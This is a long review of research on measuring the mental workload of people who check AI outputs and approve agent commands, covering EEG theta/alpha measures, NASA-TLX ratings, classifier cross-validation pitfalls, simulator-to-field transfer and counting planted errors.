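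To find out what happens while people check the AI's work, researchers have to separate checking from the rest of the task. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (Al Haque, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study that would do this. Participants would watch recordings of their own sessions and label each stretch, for example as verifying a suggestion, writing a prompt, waiting, or not thinking. One label is for accepting a suggestion with the intention of checking it later, which might worry an employer.

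### A higher ratio with less code read

*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) has already split recordings by activity, and its result complicates the idea that more delegation means a lower ratio. Eleven students used a chat assistant in one 20-minute session and a coding agent in another, working once on their own project and once on unfamiliar software. The chat assistant suggested changes for the student to apply, while the agent edited the files itself.

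The workload index was the logarithm of the theta/alpha ratio relative to rest, so 0 means the resting level. A value of 0.39 means about 1.5 times that level and 0.81 about 2.2 times. The medians were:

| Activity | Chat assistant | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing prompts | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Using the running app | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Reading the AI's output | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Reading code | 0.40 | 0.53 |

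The index was higher with the agent than with the chat assistant in every activity, yet the students read much less code. On their own projects, they looked at the code after 29% of their prompts to the agent, compared with 73% for the chat assistant. They mostly tested the agent's work by running the app, which is probably a good way to check whether a button works but wouldn't reveal a password stored where anyone could read it. A supervisor would have been wrong to take a high index as a sign that the students were scrutinising the code.

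Schutz and colleagues conclude that delegating to an agent did not reduce mental workload. Their evidence is thin, since they had usable EEG from only three people for one of the four combinations of tool and project, and they describe the EEG differences without testing them. They also had no condition without AI, so both tools might have made the work easier than programming unaided. Their findings are therefore compatible with the result from Bari and Copenhagen, where researchers compared a chat assistant with no AI.

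They also argue that the students were indifferent to the outcome when they used the agent. Their evidence is a comparison of alpha power on the left and right of the forehead, which some researchers interpret as a sign of wanting to approach or avoid something. The difference stayed near zero when the students used the agent. But the measure may have failed to detect how the students felt, especially with two electrodes this close together.

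### Work that seems faster than it is

People's own impressions of working with AI can be wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI made the tasks take 19% longer.

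The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026), which ran the trial, began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how much.

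Nobody has shown that people now judge accurately how AI affects their work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR questions whether the gains were as large as respondents reported. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgement.

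Speed and workload are different things, and neither the trial nor the follow-up shows that the work felt easier. Perhaps it did, and people mistook easier work for faster work. But the trial does show that experienced professionals can misjudge whether AI helps or hinders their own work. So if the developer says that the summaries help her check commands, her employer should count the commands she misses before accepting her judgment.

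### When more workload is a good sign

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three programs with known bugs. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written the faulty code, but the researchers told only half of the participants. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 never realised that an AI had written it.

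People who knew where the code came from fixed 57.7% of the bugs, against 44.6% for the others (p = 0.04). They also rated their effort higher on NASA-TLX (6.4 against 5.6, p = 0.04), and an eye tracker showed that their gaze rested on the text for longer in total. They did better on eight of the twelve bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. The groups were small and the main results only just significant, but it makes sense that people who looked harder would fix more bugs.

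A manager who used effort ratings to choose between the two versions of this job would have picked the one that hid the code's origin, which was easier because people did less of what the job was for.

More effort doesn't necessarily mean better checking. One participant expected the label to reduce the work, because anyone who knew that an AI had written the code could skip the repetitive parts and concentrate on the logic. If that worked, people would find just as many bugs with less effort.

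### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The best-known EEG study of people using AI, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), is sometimes cited as evidence that AI makes people disengage mentally. Its 54 participants wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided, and 18 of them returned for a session in which they changed tools. The researchers reported that connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes vary together, was weakest in the chatbot group.

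The study measured connectivity, which is different from band power, and its participants were writing essays rather than overseeing an AI. They didn't have to approve what an AI did, and the researchers didn't count how many AI mistakes they caught. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add that lower connectivity needn't mean less engagement and could, for example, reflect a change of strategy. They also point out that the researchers counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another, which doesn't show how strong the connections were in either group.

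### Why watching is tiring

Vigilance tasks can also produce high workload, as Hart noted, although so far low workload has appeared to be the danger. High workload in these tasks seems odd until one considers what people put their effort into.

Writing software holds the developer's attention because each line leads to the next and mistakes show up when she runs the program. An agent's log is nearly always fine, so when she watches one, nothing on the screen requires a response. She has hardly anything to think about, but she has to keep bringing her attention back to the log so that she is ready to think at any moment.

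*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to older research on automation. Bainbridge (1983) called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Researchers also describe an out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only watch a system lose track of what it is doing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents recreate both problems, since users can go for long stretches without being needed and then have to understand a complicated situation immediately. Their position paper gathers evidence from other fields and doesn't test the claim on people who oversee agents.

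Complacency is a different problem from tiredness, although both lead to missed errors. It means checking a reliable system less than one should. Suppose that one command in 200 is dangerous and that a proper check takes half a minute:

- Time spent checking per dangerous command = 200 × 0.5 minutes = 100 minutes

For most of those 100 minutes, careful checking looks like wasted effort. Even if the developer is neither lazy nor tired, she may gradually do less of it. She will usually see no bad result, so doing even less will seem reasonable.

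The same monitoring job, with the same demands, could therefore produce a high workload score in her first week, when she is struggling to stay alert, and a low one in her fourth, when she no longer tries. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that she had got used to the job.

Lost skill could have a similar effect. If she hasn't worked on the code herself for months, she may find the commands easy to approve because she no longer knows what could go wrong. EEG wouldn't settle the matter, because drowsiness affects the ratio too.

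### Reading workload together with errors caught

A workload reading is much easier to interpret alongside a count of the errors the person caught. The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of the two and what an employer might do about it.

| | Few errors caught | Many errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low workload | She has probably stopped checking, or doesn't recognise the errors. Cut the routine prompts, or train her. | Checking has probably become easier. Keep the change. |
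| High workload | She has too much to check, is struggling to stay alert, or finds the errors too hard. Slow the pace, shorten the shifts, or explain the commands better. | She is checking carefully, at a cost. Make the work easier, and watch whether she still catches as much. |

"Low" and "high" have to be judged against her other sessions, because no single score marks overload for everyone. If her theta and her ratings disagree, they put her in different boxes, and the table doesn't show which is right.

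Tang and colleagues' participants fit the table fairly well. Those who knew about Copilot were nearer the bottom right, and the others were nearer the top left. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with noisy images, people accepted more wrong advice when their theta/alpha ratio was high, so that result belongs at the bottom left. Hyrax's testers caught few dangerous commands, but nobody can tell which row they were in without a workload measure. The students in Bari and Copenhagen and the air traffic controllers who saw a heatmap had lower ratios in some comparisons, but nobody counted the AI errors they missed, so we can't tell which column they were in.

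Counting only the errors caught would give a perfect score to a developer who rejected every command, so the employer also has to count the safe commands she rejects. The count also varies by chance when there are few errors to catch. If she catches 80% of dangerous commands on average and an hour contains three, she will miss at least one in about half of her hours. Employers usually have to plant errors to get enough cases.

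A good total can also hide a loss of scrutiny when the AI does part of the checking. Suppose the employer plants 100 dangerous commands, and the new summaries give a clear warning about 90 of them:

| | Caught before the summaries | Caught with the summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 commands the summaries warn about | 72 | 90 |
| 10 commands the summaries describe as harmless | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 91 |

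Her workload has dropped and she catches more than before, which puts her in the top right box. The summaries have helped, but she now misses almost all the commands that they get wrong, which are the ones the employer still needs a person to catch. The employer has to count those commands separately to see this.

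## Do differences found in a laboratory simulator hold in real oversight work?

The employer could test the command summaries in a laboratory before giving them to developers who can change a live database. Suppose twenty volunteers each spend forty minutes on simulated prompts, and both theta power and NASA-TLX scores are lower with the summaries. To conclude that the developers will miss fewer dangerous commands, the employer has to assume that the difference would appear again on another day, in other people, with other work and outside the simulator. The employer also has to assume that lower workload means fewer misses. Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

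### A drone that herds ground vehicles

For *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues (2020) built a simulator in which sixteen people steered a drone that guided four ground vehicles to a destination. The vehicles kept formation by themselves. The researchers made the job harder by delaying the information on the screen, dropping video frames, or both. Each combination lasted four minutes and came up twice in a session of about 50 minutes. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 during the task, and a sensor in the mouse measured their heart rate.

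| Delay | Frames lost per second | Average rating | Average heart rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 1 | 4.4 | 72.5 |
| 9 seconds | 1 | 4.7 | 73.8 |
| 1 second | 9 | 5.0 | 78.9 |
| 9 seconds | 9 | 5.9 | 83.7 |

The four conditions ranked in the same order on ratings and heart rate, although on each measure only the easiest and hardest differed significantly. The researchers also recorded EEG with a 14-electrode headset and trained classifiers to recognise the condition. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 49% with the theta/alpha ratio alone, 70% with beta alone, and about 82% with the 19 most useful combinations of band and electrode.

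Fernandez Rojas and colleagues conclude that these 19 features are more sensitive than ratings or heart rate because the features separated three of the six pairs of conditions instead of one. But the researchers had chosen the features for their ability to tell the same conditions apart in the same people, which gave EEG an advantage. The top feature was beta above the left ear, near a muscle that tightens when people clench their teeth, so the classifier may have partly detected tension. The researchers also did not measure errors caught.

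### How shuffled windows inflate accuracy

The 82% may also be too high because the test data may have overlapped with the training data. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and kept 30% of the data for testing. If they drew the test windows at random, about 91% of them (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) shared half their signal with at least one training window.

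Shuffling windows before dividing them into training and test sets, which Kingphai and Moshfeghi warn against, inflates accuracy even when the windows don't overlap. Suppose the developer does an easy block of prompts, then two hard ones, then another easy one. Her theta doesn't respond to difficulty at all and only rises as she gets tired. A simple classifier gives each test window the label of the training window with the closest theta:

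| Block | Theta in three neighbouring windows | Test on the middle window, train on all the others | Test on the whole block, train on the other blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, easy | 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | "Easy", right | "Hard", wrong |
| 2, hard | 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 | "Hard", right | "Hard", right |
| 3, hard | 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 | "Hard", right | "Hard", right |
| 4, easy | 9.0, 9.1, 9.2 | "Easy", right | "Hard", wrong |

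Theta averages 6.6 in both the easy and the hard blocks, so it does not indicate workload. Yet the classifier labels every middle window correctly, because each has a neighbour from its own block only 0.1 away. When the classifier labels a whole new block, it is right half the time, the same as guessing.

Much the same happens with real recordings. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* (White and Power, 2023). White and Power randomly relabelled half the blocks in recordings of people's emotional states, and the accuracy from shuffled windows didn't fall, so the classifiers were evidently recognising blocks. White and Power add that testing on whole blocks can underestimate accuracy, because a classifier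 trained on only a few blocks may learn their peculiarities.

Schroeder and colleagues then measured the problem in three n-back datasets with 74 people. The choice of how to split training and test data changed accuracy by up to 12.7% for one type of classifier and up to 30.4% for another, so a careless split can also make the wrong method look best.

*Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 83 studies and found random splits in 37% of them. In one study, a network was right 99% of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on the same people, and 66.8% of the time with new people. Each person had given one workload rating for the task and another for rest, so the network could score well by identifying whose EEG it was and outputting that person's rating.

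### The same person on another day

Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022) organised the best test of whether a classifier still works on another day, a competition described in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*. Fifteen people did NASA's multitasking simulation at three levels of difficulty on three days, a week apart. Entrants received labelled recordings from the first two days and had to label every two-second window from the third. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the organisers treated accuracy up to about 38% as chance.

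The winning team was right 54.3% of the time. It used Riemannian geometry, which compares recordings by how the signals at different electrodes vary together. Three of the ten valid entries did no better than chance, even though they had done very well when their teams trained them on data from one of the first two days and tested them on data from the other.

The task should, if anything, have made classification easier, because Roy and colleagues raised the difficulty mainly by adding subtasks, such as radio messages. A classifier could have done well by detecting that someone was listening to a radio. However, an employer would hardly need an answer every two seconds. Averaging over five minutes would help a lot if the errors were independent, but less if they came from something that lasted all day, such as a slightly different cap position or a bad night's sleep. The entrants also did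 not use the third day's recordings to adjust their models. A few minutes of calibration each morning might improve the result, but the developer would have to do it.

Kingphai and Moshfeghi reviewed 108 deep learning studies and concluded that hardly any had explored this step thoroughly. *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset* (Hinss, Jahanpour and colleagues, 2023) has since made such tests much easier to run by providing over 100 hours of recordings from 29 people on three days.

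### A new person

Results for new people range from almost perfect to poor, and the kind of task seems to matter a great deal. To compare studies with different numbers of workload levels, Pušica and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy:

- Kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

The table applies this to some of the best results in their review and to the competition winner, assuming equal amounts of data at each level.

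| Task | Tested on | Levels | Accuracy | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising letters | New people | 4 | 98.2% | 0.98 |
| Mental arithmetic | New people | 2 | 97.2% | 0.94 |
| Multitasking | New sessions | 4 | 66.2% | 0.55 |
| Multitasking | New people | 2 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Air traffic control | New people | 4 | 55% | 0.40 |
| Multitasking (competition winner) | A new day | 3 | 54.3% | 0.31 |

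Oversight resembles the lower rows more than the upper ones. The first row needs a caveat because its study had 13 participants and adapted the model to each new person. The table shows the best results from many attempts, so an employer who copied one of the methods should expect worse results. In the chart experiment, a model trained on 18 people and tested on the remaining one did no better than guessing on average.

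In the multitasking and air traffic control studies in the table, the higher workload levels were the hardest to tell apart. The four-level multitasking model recognised rest and low workload fairly well but often confused medium with high, the distinction a supervisor would most want to make. Another study reached 92% accuracy, but the hard version of its task had 24 times as many events as the easy one, and the classifier needed three and a half minutes of EEG for each decision.

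Pušica and colleagues also found higher accuracy in multitasking studies that took their labels from subjective ratings, and inferred that such ratings are highly relevant in complex tasks. They may be right, but one of the two studies they highlight used a dataset in which the low ratings came mostly from rest, so part of that study's 94.4% accuracy probably reflects the difference between resting and doing a task.

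### Another task

The evidence suggests that a classifier trained on a standard memory test would not transfer well to other tasks, so developers with different jobs probably could not all use the same ten-minute calibration. Pušica and colleagues describe an experiment with three memory tasks in which classifiers were right 86–89% of the time within a task but did worse than chance on the others. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on an n-back task and applied it to a flight simulation, where its output did not correlate with the difficulty of the flight.

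Some attempts to transfer a classifier between tasks succeeded. One model classified workload across a memory task and an arithmetic task with 89% accuracy, but the arithmetic also required people to remember things, and participants found the corresponding levels of the two tasks about equally demanding. Other researchers reached 87% and 94% with levels that were far apart, such as adding one-digit numbers and adding three-digit numbers. Accuracy across four versions of the n-back was 81%. These results suggest that a classifier can transfer if the new task makes similar demands, or if the levels differ so much that almost any sign of effort is enough to tell them apart.

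Kingphai and Moshfeghi cite a less favourable result of 30% accuracy between a multitasking test and one where people name the colours of words. They call this above chance, but if there were three workload levels, guessing would give 33%.

A change of mood may affect workload classifiers less than a change of task. In *EEG-based workload estimation across affective contexts*, Mühl, Jeunet and Lotte (2014) had 24 people do the same task in stressful and non-stressful conditions, and found that workload classifiers could transfer between the two. But the developer's tasks also change. She may approve database commands on Monday and read a long plan for new software on Thursday, and nobody has shown that a classifier trained on one of these tasks would work on the other.

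A classifier trained on one job can fail on another even if theta rises with difficulty in both, because theta may start from a different level or rise at different electrodes. A researcher who tested each job separately would still find the effect in both. These failures therefore mean that the employer can't apply a laboratory cut-off at work, but the summaries could still lower theta there.

### From the simulator to the real job

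A simulator can agree with the real job on which version of a task is easier and on how much easier it is. Suppose NASA-TLX scores in the laboratory average 60 with the old prompts and 50 with the summaries, while at work they average 45 and 43. The summaries are easier in both settings, but the difference shrinks from 10 points to 2. An employer could rely on the laboratory result to choose the easier version, but would be misled if they paid for the summaries expecting a 10-point reduction.

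Research on flying provides a few comparisons between simulators and real work. In *In silico vs. Over the Clouds*, pilots had to remember and read back air traffic control instructions at two levels of difficulty, in a simulator and in a real aircraft. The researchers measured brain activation by using infrared light to track oxygen at the front of the brain, so the study provides no evidence about EEG. Performance was worse at the harder level in both settings, but the drop was larger in the air. Brain activation was higher in the air than in the simulator only at the harder level. The harder task therefore had an effect in the same direction in both settings, but the effect was smaller in the simulator.

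Classification accuracy didn't differ significantly between the simulator and the aircraft (p = 0.67). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained in one would work in the other.

*Assessment of the static upright balance index and brain blood oxygen levels* compared 15 pilots' NASA-TLX scores for simulated and real flights. Pilots who gave higher ratings for one tended to give higher ratings for the other, in mental demand, effort and the total. This is limited support for simulators, because the correlation would be perfect even if every pilot scored exactly 20 points higher in the air. It could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

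*Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* used a real light aircraft, but notes that most EEG research on pilots has used simulators. A review, *Electro-Encephalography and Electro-Oculography in Aeronautics*, describes a study of military helicopter pilots in real flights, which found that EEG power in the higher frequency bands was higher during takeoff and landing than during less demanding phases. This is the expected pattern if EEG power reflects workload, but takeoff and landing also involve more movement and tension, and muscle activity affects those bands most.

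Heart rate has a similar problem. Kingphai and Moshfeghi describe a study in which it rose with mental effort while people were sitting but not while they were walking. The order of the drone conditions by heart rate might therefore hold for an operator at a desk but disappear for one who walks around a site with a tablet. This is less of a concern for developers, who sit in much the same way in the laboratory and at work.

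Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, suggest moving from the laboratory to real work in stages. The first stage is a computer game, which is cheap and attracts volunteers but is a poor match for the job. The next stages are a trainer that reproduces the core of the task, a full simulator, and finally the job itself, where measurement can disrupt the work. This order lets researchers drop useless sensors before involving professionals. The proposal is sensible, but a measure that fails in the game might have worked in the control tower, so early failures should also be interpreted with some caution.

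### From lower workload to fewer missed errors

A workload difference that holds in real oversight work may still have no effect on errors. In *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, researchers adjusted the difficulty of simulated flights to each pilot. Theta power and workload ratings differed clearly between difficulty levels, but performance didn't differ significantly. This is consistent with the pilots having enough spare capacity to compensate.

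Other studies did find a link between workload and performance. In *Using machine learning methods and EEG to discriminate aircraft pilot cognitive workload*, 21 naval students flew three simulated scenarios. Higher workload, measured by EEG, went with worse flying, though some students had higher workload and flew just as well. John (2023), in *Real-time Mental Workload Detection and Alert System with Brain Computer Interface*, studied people who physically guided an industrial blasting robot and found that they became less aware of errors as their workload increased. This task is closer to oversight than flying is, because it involves noticing a machine's unexpected behaviour.

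The size of the link matters as well. Suppose the summaries lower theta by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of theta adds 0.3 standard deviations to the number of misses:

- Expected fall in misses = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations

This would be hard to detect, and it assumes that theta reflects something that causes misses. Summaries that lower workload by discouraging people from reading the commands could lower theta and increase misses. The experiment with noisy images linked a high theta/alpha ratio to accepting wrong advice, but it was also a laboratory task, with an image every few seconds and an AI that was often wrong.

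### What laboratory tasks leave out

Volunteers in a simulator know that their mistakes have no real consequences. The larger effects in real flight suggest that consequences can change how people respond to difficulty, though real aircraft differ from simulators in many other ways. A developer volunteering in a study may also skim a command that she would check twice if it could delete her own team's data.

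Most sessions are also short. Hamann and Carstengerdes, in *Windows into the mind* (2026), note that fatigue starts to affect EEG after about 45 minutes of a task, and a shift lasts many times longer. They warn that workload and fatigue have opposite effects on alpha, which may cancel out, so a system that relies on alpha would miss someone who is both overloaded and tired. Comparing two experiments, they also found that frontal theta responded to both states. A short laboratory session keeps fatigue from obscuring the effects of workload, which makes its results easier to interpret but less representative of real oversight work.

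They suggest using context from the aircraft to tell workload from fatigue. High frontal activity with a system failure message probably means workload, while the same activity after hours of uneventful flight probably means fatigue. An employer could similarly use the time since the developer's last break and the number of prompts waiting.

Expertise could change the results in either direction. An expert may recognise a safe command at a glance, so summaries that help students a lot would help her very little. But she may also have stopped expecting trouble. Unusually, the air traffic control experiment tested both experts and students, and the theta/alpha ratio fell similarly in both groups with the heatmap.

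Laboratory tasks also tend to present one short item at a time, whereas a developer overseeing an agent may have to read several pages, return to an earlier paragraph and compare it with a file. If the agent has worked for four hours before she looks, she must first reconstruct what it did, and a mistake in the first hour may have affected everything after it. The hard part of her job is then deciding what to look at, and a task with a fixed sequence of prompts doesn't require that decision.

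### Twenty errors in a hundred, or one in two hundred

Laboratory tasks usually contain far more errors than a deployed system would produce. The AI in the noisy-image experiment was wrong 20% of the time, and half of the sentences in the hallucination experiment were false. Researchers need enough errors to analyse, but the higher error rate also changes the overseer's job.

Suppose it takes half a minute to check an output, and another three minutes to deal with each error found. For simplicity, the reviewer finds every error:

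| | 20% of outputs wrong | 0.5% of outputs wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 20 in 100 outputs | 1 in 200 outputs |
| Average time to review 100 outputs | 100 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 110 minutes | 100 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 51.5 minutes |
| Chance that 100 outputs contain no error | Practically zero | 61% |

When 20% of outputs contain errors, the reviewer spends more than half her time dealing with them, and finding one every few minutes reminds her that checking is worthwhile. When only 0.5% do, the same number of outputs takes less than half as long, and most batches of 100 contain no errors. She has less to do, but staying alert is harder, so her workload could be lower or higher than in the laboratory. She may well stop reading the outputs, even if she would stay alert at the higher error rate.

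The error rate can also change which of two designs takes less effort to use. For example, a warning label might appear on 90% of dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones. If 20% of 200 commands are dangerous, the reviewer sees 36 correct warnings and 8 false ones. If only 0.5% are dangerous, the same label gives her about one correct warning and ten false ones. In the laboratory it would probably save her effort, but at work it would mostly interrupt her, and she might learn to ignore it.

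Planting errors only partly solves this. If the employer adds two dangerous commands to every hundred, the developer meets errors about five times as often, which may make her more alert. She could then catch a larger share of the planted errors than she would of the errors in an ordinary week.

### What a simulator result licenses

If the summaries lower workload in a well-controlled simulator, the employer can conclude that they made that task easier for people like the participants, at that error rate and for that length of time. This is a good reason to try them at work before other designs. It is also reasonable to drop a design that overloads people in forty quiet minutes. But the employer can't predict from this result how many points the summaries will take off NASA-TLX scores at work, what theta level means overload, or whether fewer dangerous commands will get through.

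Answering those questions would require a field study of the developers' real commands. The employer could randomly assign shifts to the old prompts or the summaries for several weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off. The researchers should choose the workload measure in advance, including the electrodes and frequency limits. They would also need a count of missed errors that doesn't depend on the developers, for example from a second reviewer who doesn't know which version was in use.

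The count requires a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the study needs about 80 errors with each version:

- At 20% wrong: 80 / 0.2 = 400 outputs per version
- At 0.5% wrong: 80 / 0.005 = 16,000 outputs per version

Forty developers who each review 100 commands a day would finish the 32,000 outputs in eight working days, while a single developer would need 320. The study would actually need more than 32,000 outputs, because one person's catches tend to resemble each other and don't count as fully independent evidence. Someone would also have to determine which of the commands were dangerous, which may cost more than the rest of the study.

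Missing ratings are another likely problem. Grzeszczuk and colleagues mention a two-week experiment in a simulated lunar base where even the researchers taking part struggled to complete short reports regularly. If developers skip the questionnaire on their busiest days, the average workload will look too low. They may also change their answers for fear that their employer will use the readings to judge them.

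To show that the measure itself transfers, the researchers would have to use it to predict misses in later weeks, for developers and projects that weren't used to choose it. If its predictions failed, the summaries might still prove useful, because the employer could see from the error count alone that fewer dangerous commands were getting through.

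## When is NASA-TLX enough, and when is EEG worth adding?

The employer could hand out a questionnaire about the command summaries this week. An EEG study would take months and need someone who can clean the recordings. Whether that is worth it depends on what the employer wants to decide. Kosch and colleagues note that researchers in human-computer interaction mostly use questionnaires to evaluate an interface afterwards, and turn to physiological sensing to follow workload during a task or adapt a system to it. For oversight, the choice looks roughly like this:

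| Purpose | Is NASA-TLX enough? | Does EEG add anything? | What else is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing two interfaces | Usually, if the question is which one feels like less work | Rarely | Errors caught, false alarms and time per item |
| Finding overload within a session | No, because one rating covers the whole session | Possibly, averaged over many similar moments | A log of what happened when, and brief ratings at natural breaks |
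| Adapting a system in real time | No | Possibly, if the model works for this person, task and day | A simpler estimate from the system's own logs, to see whether EEG beats it |
| Screening individual overseers | No | No | Many planted errors, over several sessions |
| Showing that oversight works | No | No | Planted errors, real errors found later, and proof that overseers can intervene |

A workload measure could do the most harm if employers used it to screen developers. Suppose theta power had a correlation of −0.3 with the share of errors people catch, which would be a respectable result. If an employer picked out the half of its developers with the most theta power, about 60% of them would have below-average catch rates, compared with 50% if it picked them at random.

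### Three studies that relied on ratings

In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to collect rocks with a simulated lunar robot arm. In one mode, they steered the arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock, pressed a button to confirm, watched the robot pick it up, and then chose where to put it in the same way. The second mode is fairly close to approving an AI's actions.

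The average raw TLX score was 14.27 points lower with gaze control (18.26 against 32.54, 95% confidence interval for the difference 4.46 to 24.09). This is enough to show which mode felt like less work. EEG would have added little, and it would have been hard to interpret because the hand movements needed to use the joystick change alpha and beta power.

The ratings couldn't show which parts of the job had become easier. Participants rated each mode once, after all twelve trials, so each score covers both easy and precise placements, with and without alarms to answer. When the rock had to go in a small square, gaze control failed 18 times in 144 and the joystick 9 times in 144 (odds ratio 2.16, interval 1.09 to 4.26). Participants still rated their overall performance as better with gaze control. But when the researchers asked about the tasks separately, a slight majority preferred the joystick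 for precise placement. Separate TLX ratings for the two kinds of placement would have been an easy improvement.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on it. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side the danger came from, or both. They filled in NASA-TLX after every trial, and scores were higher for the drone than for the car (p < 0.001). Scores didn't differ significantly between the three interfaces (p = 0.46), but self-rated situational awareness was higher with the vest.

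Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest improved awareness without increasing workload. But with 18 people, the 95% interval around a difference between two interfaces extends about half a standard deviation of the individual changes in each direction, so a moderate increase in workload is still possible. The awareness result is based on participants' own ratings. The researchers could have scored participants' reports of how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, but the paper gives no accuracy figures. People rated their awareness higher with the vest alone, when the screens were off, than with the cameras alone. They may have noticed more, or the vest may have made them more confident. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the awareness questionnaire was more closely related to confidence than to what people knew.

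Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, used a much shorter rating. Across two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of a drone swarm in which one drone vanished partway through. After each clip, they named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers wanted to know whether the size of the previous swarm affected the next rating. A single questionnaire at the end couldn't have shown this.

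When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, people tended to rate the task as more work than when the swarm's size hadn't changed. When it had just grown by two or four, they tended to rate the task as the same or less work. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. After a change of eight drones, accuracy fell if the swarm had grown and rose if it had shrunk, but ratings no longer differed. A designer would have needed both measures to detect the effects of both small and large changes.

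Hunt and colleagues think that workload lingers after a small decrease and that a large change resets it. But the apparent lingering may only reflect people staying close to their previous answer. Someone who has just rated their workload a 5 with ten drones may give the same rating with eight. The paper also reports averages and standard errors without statistically testing the differences. EEG could in principle distinguish lingering workload from a habit of repeating answers, but it would have to detect a difference of two drones in seven seconds, and earlier studies failed to detect some much larger differences over several minutes.

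### How many people a study needs

If the same people use both interfaces, the required number depends on *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level:

- People needed ≈ 7.85 / d² + 2

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The 2 is a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the sample.

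| Effect (d) | People needed | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 16 | Slightly less than the TLX difference with the robot arm (0.775) |
| 0.5 | 34 | |
| 0.25 | 128 | About the pooled effect of workload on alpha |
| 0.2 | 199 | Theta in the 2025 multitasking study |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many participants. This is a particular problem for EEG, because two versions of a permission prompt may differ only slightly.

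Questionnaires also need large samples to detect small differences. Individual changes in the robot arm study had a standard deviation of about 18 points (14.27 / 0.775). If changes in the developers' scores vary as much, the employer would need about 108 developers to detect a 5-point difference between two interfaces.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 16 people, a difference has to reach 0.53 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.25, any significant result in the right direction will be more than twice that size. An employer who reads about a large EEG difference in a dozen people should expect the true difference to be smaller.

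### When EEG earns its cost

EEG is most likely to be worth adding when the research question is about workload at particular moments and asking for ratings would interrupt the task. The design also has to control the main confounds, and the researchers have to specify their prediction in advance.

Suppose the employer suspects that developers miss dangerous commands just after a burst of prompts. A rating at the end of the hour can't test this, and a rating after each burst would give the developers a rest that might prevent the misses. EEG could record their brain activity without interrupting the work.

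To make the comparison fair, the researchers would plant equally difficult commands after bursts and after quiet stretches, keep the screen layout the same, and spread the bursts over the hour so that tiredness doesn't build up in one condition. They would also write down a specific prediction beforehand, because otherwise they could find an explanation for any result. For example, they might predict that theta power (4 to 8 Hz) at Fz will be higher in the ten seconds before a command the developer misses than before one the developer catches.

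Even then, the researchers would have little data. A developer who misses 4 of 20 planted commands provides only 40 seconds of EEG from before her misses. And if the prediction holds, the researchers still have to show that theta predicts misses better than the number of prompts in the last minute and the time she spent on each command, both of which the computer records anyway.

### Catching seeded errors

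Neither EEG nor NASA-TLX can replace a count of how many planted errors the overseer stops.

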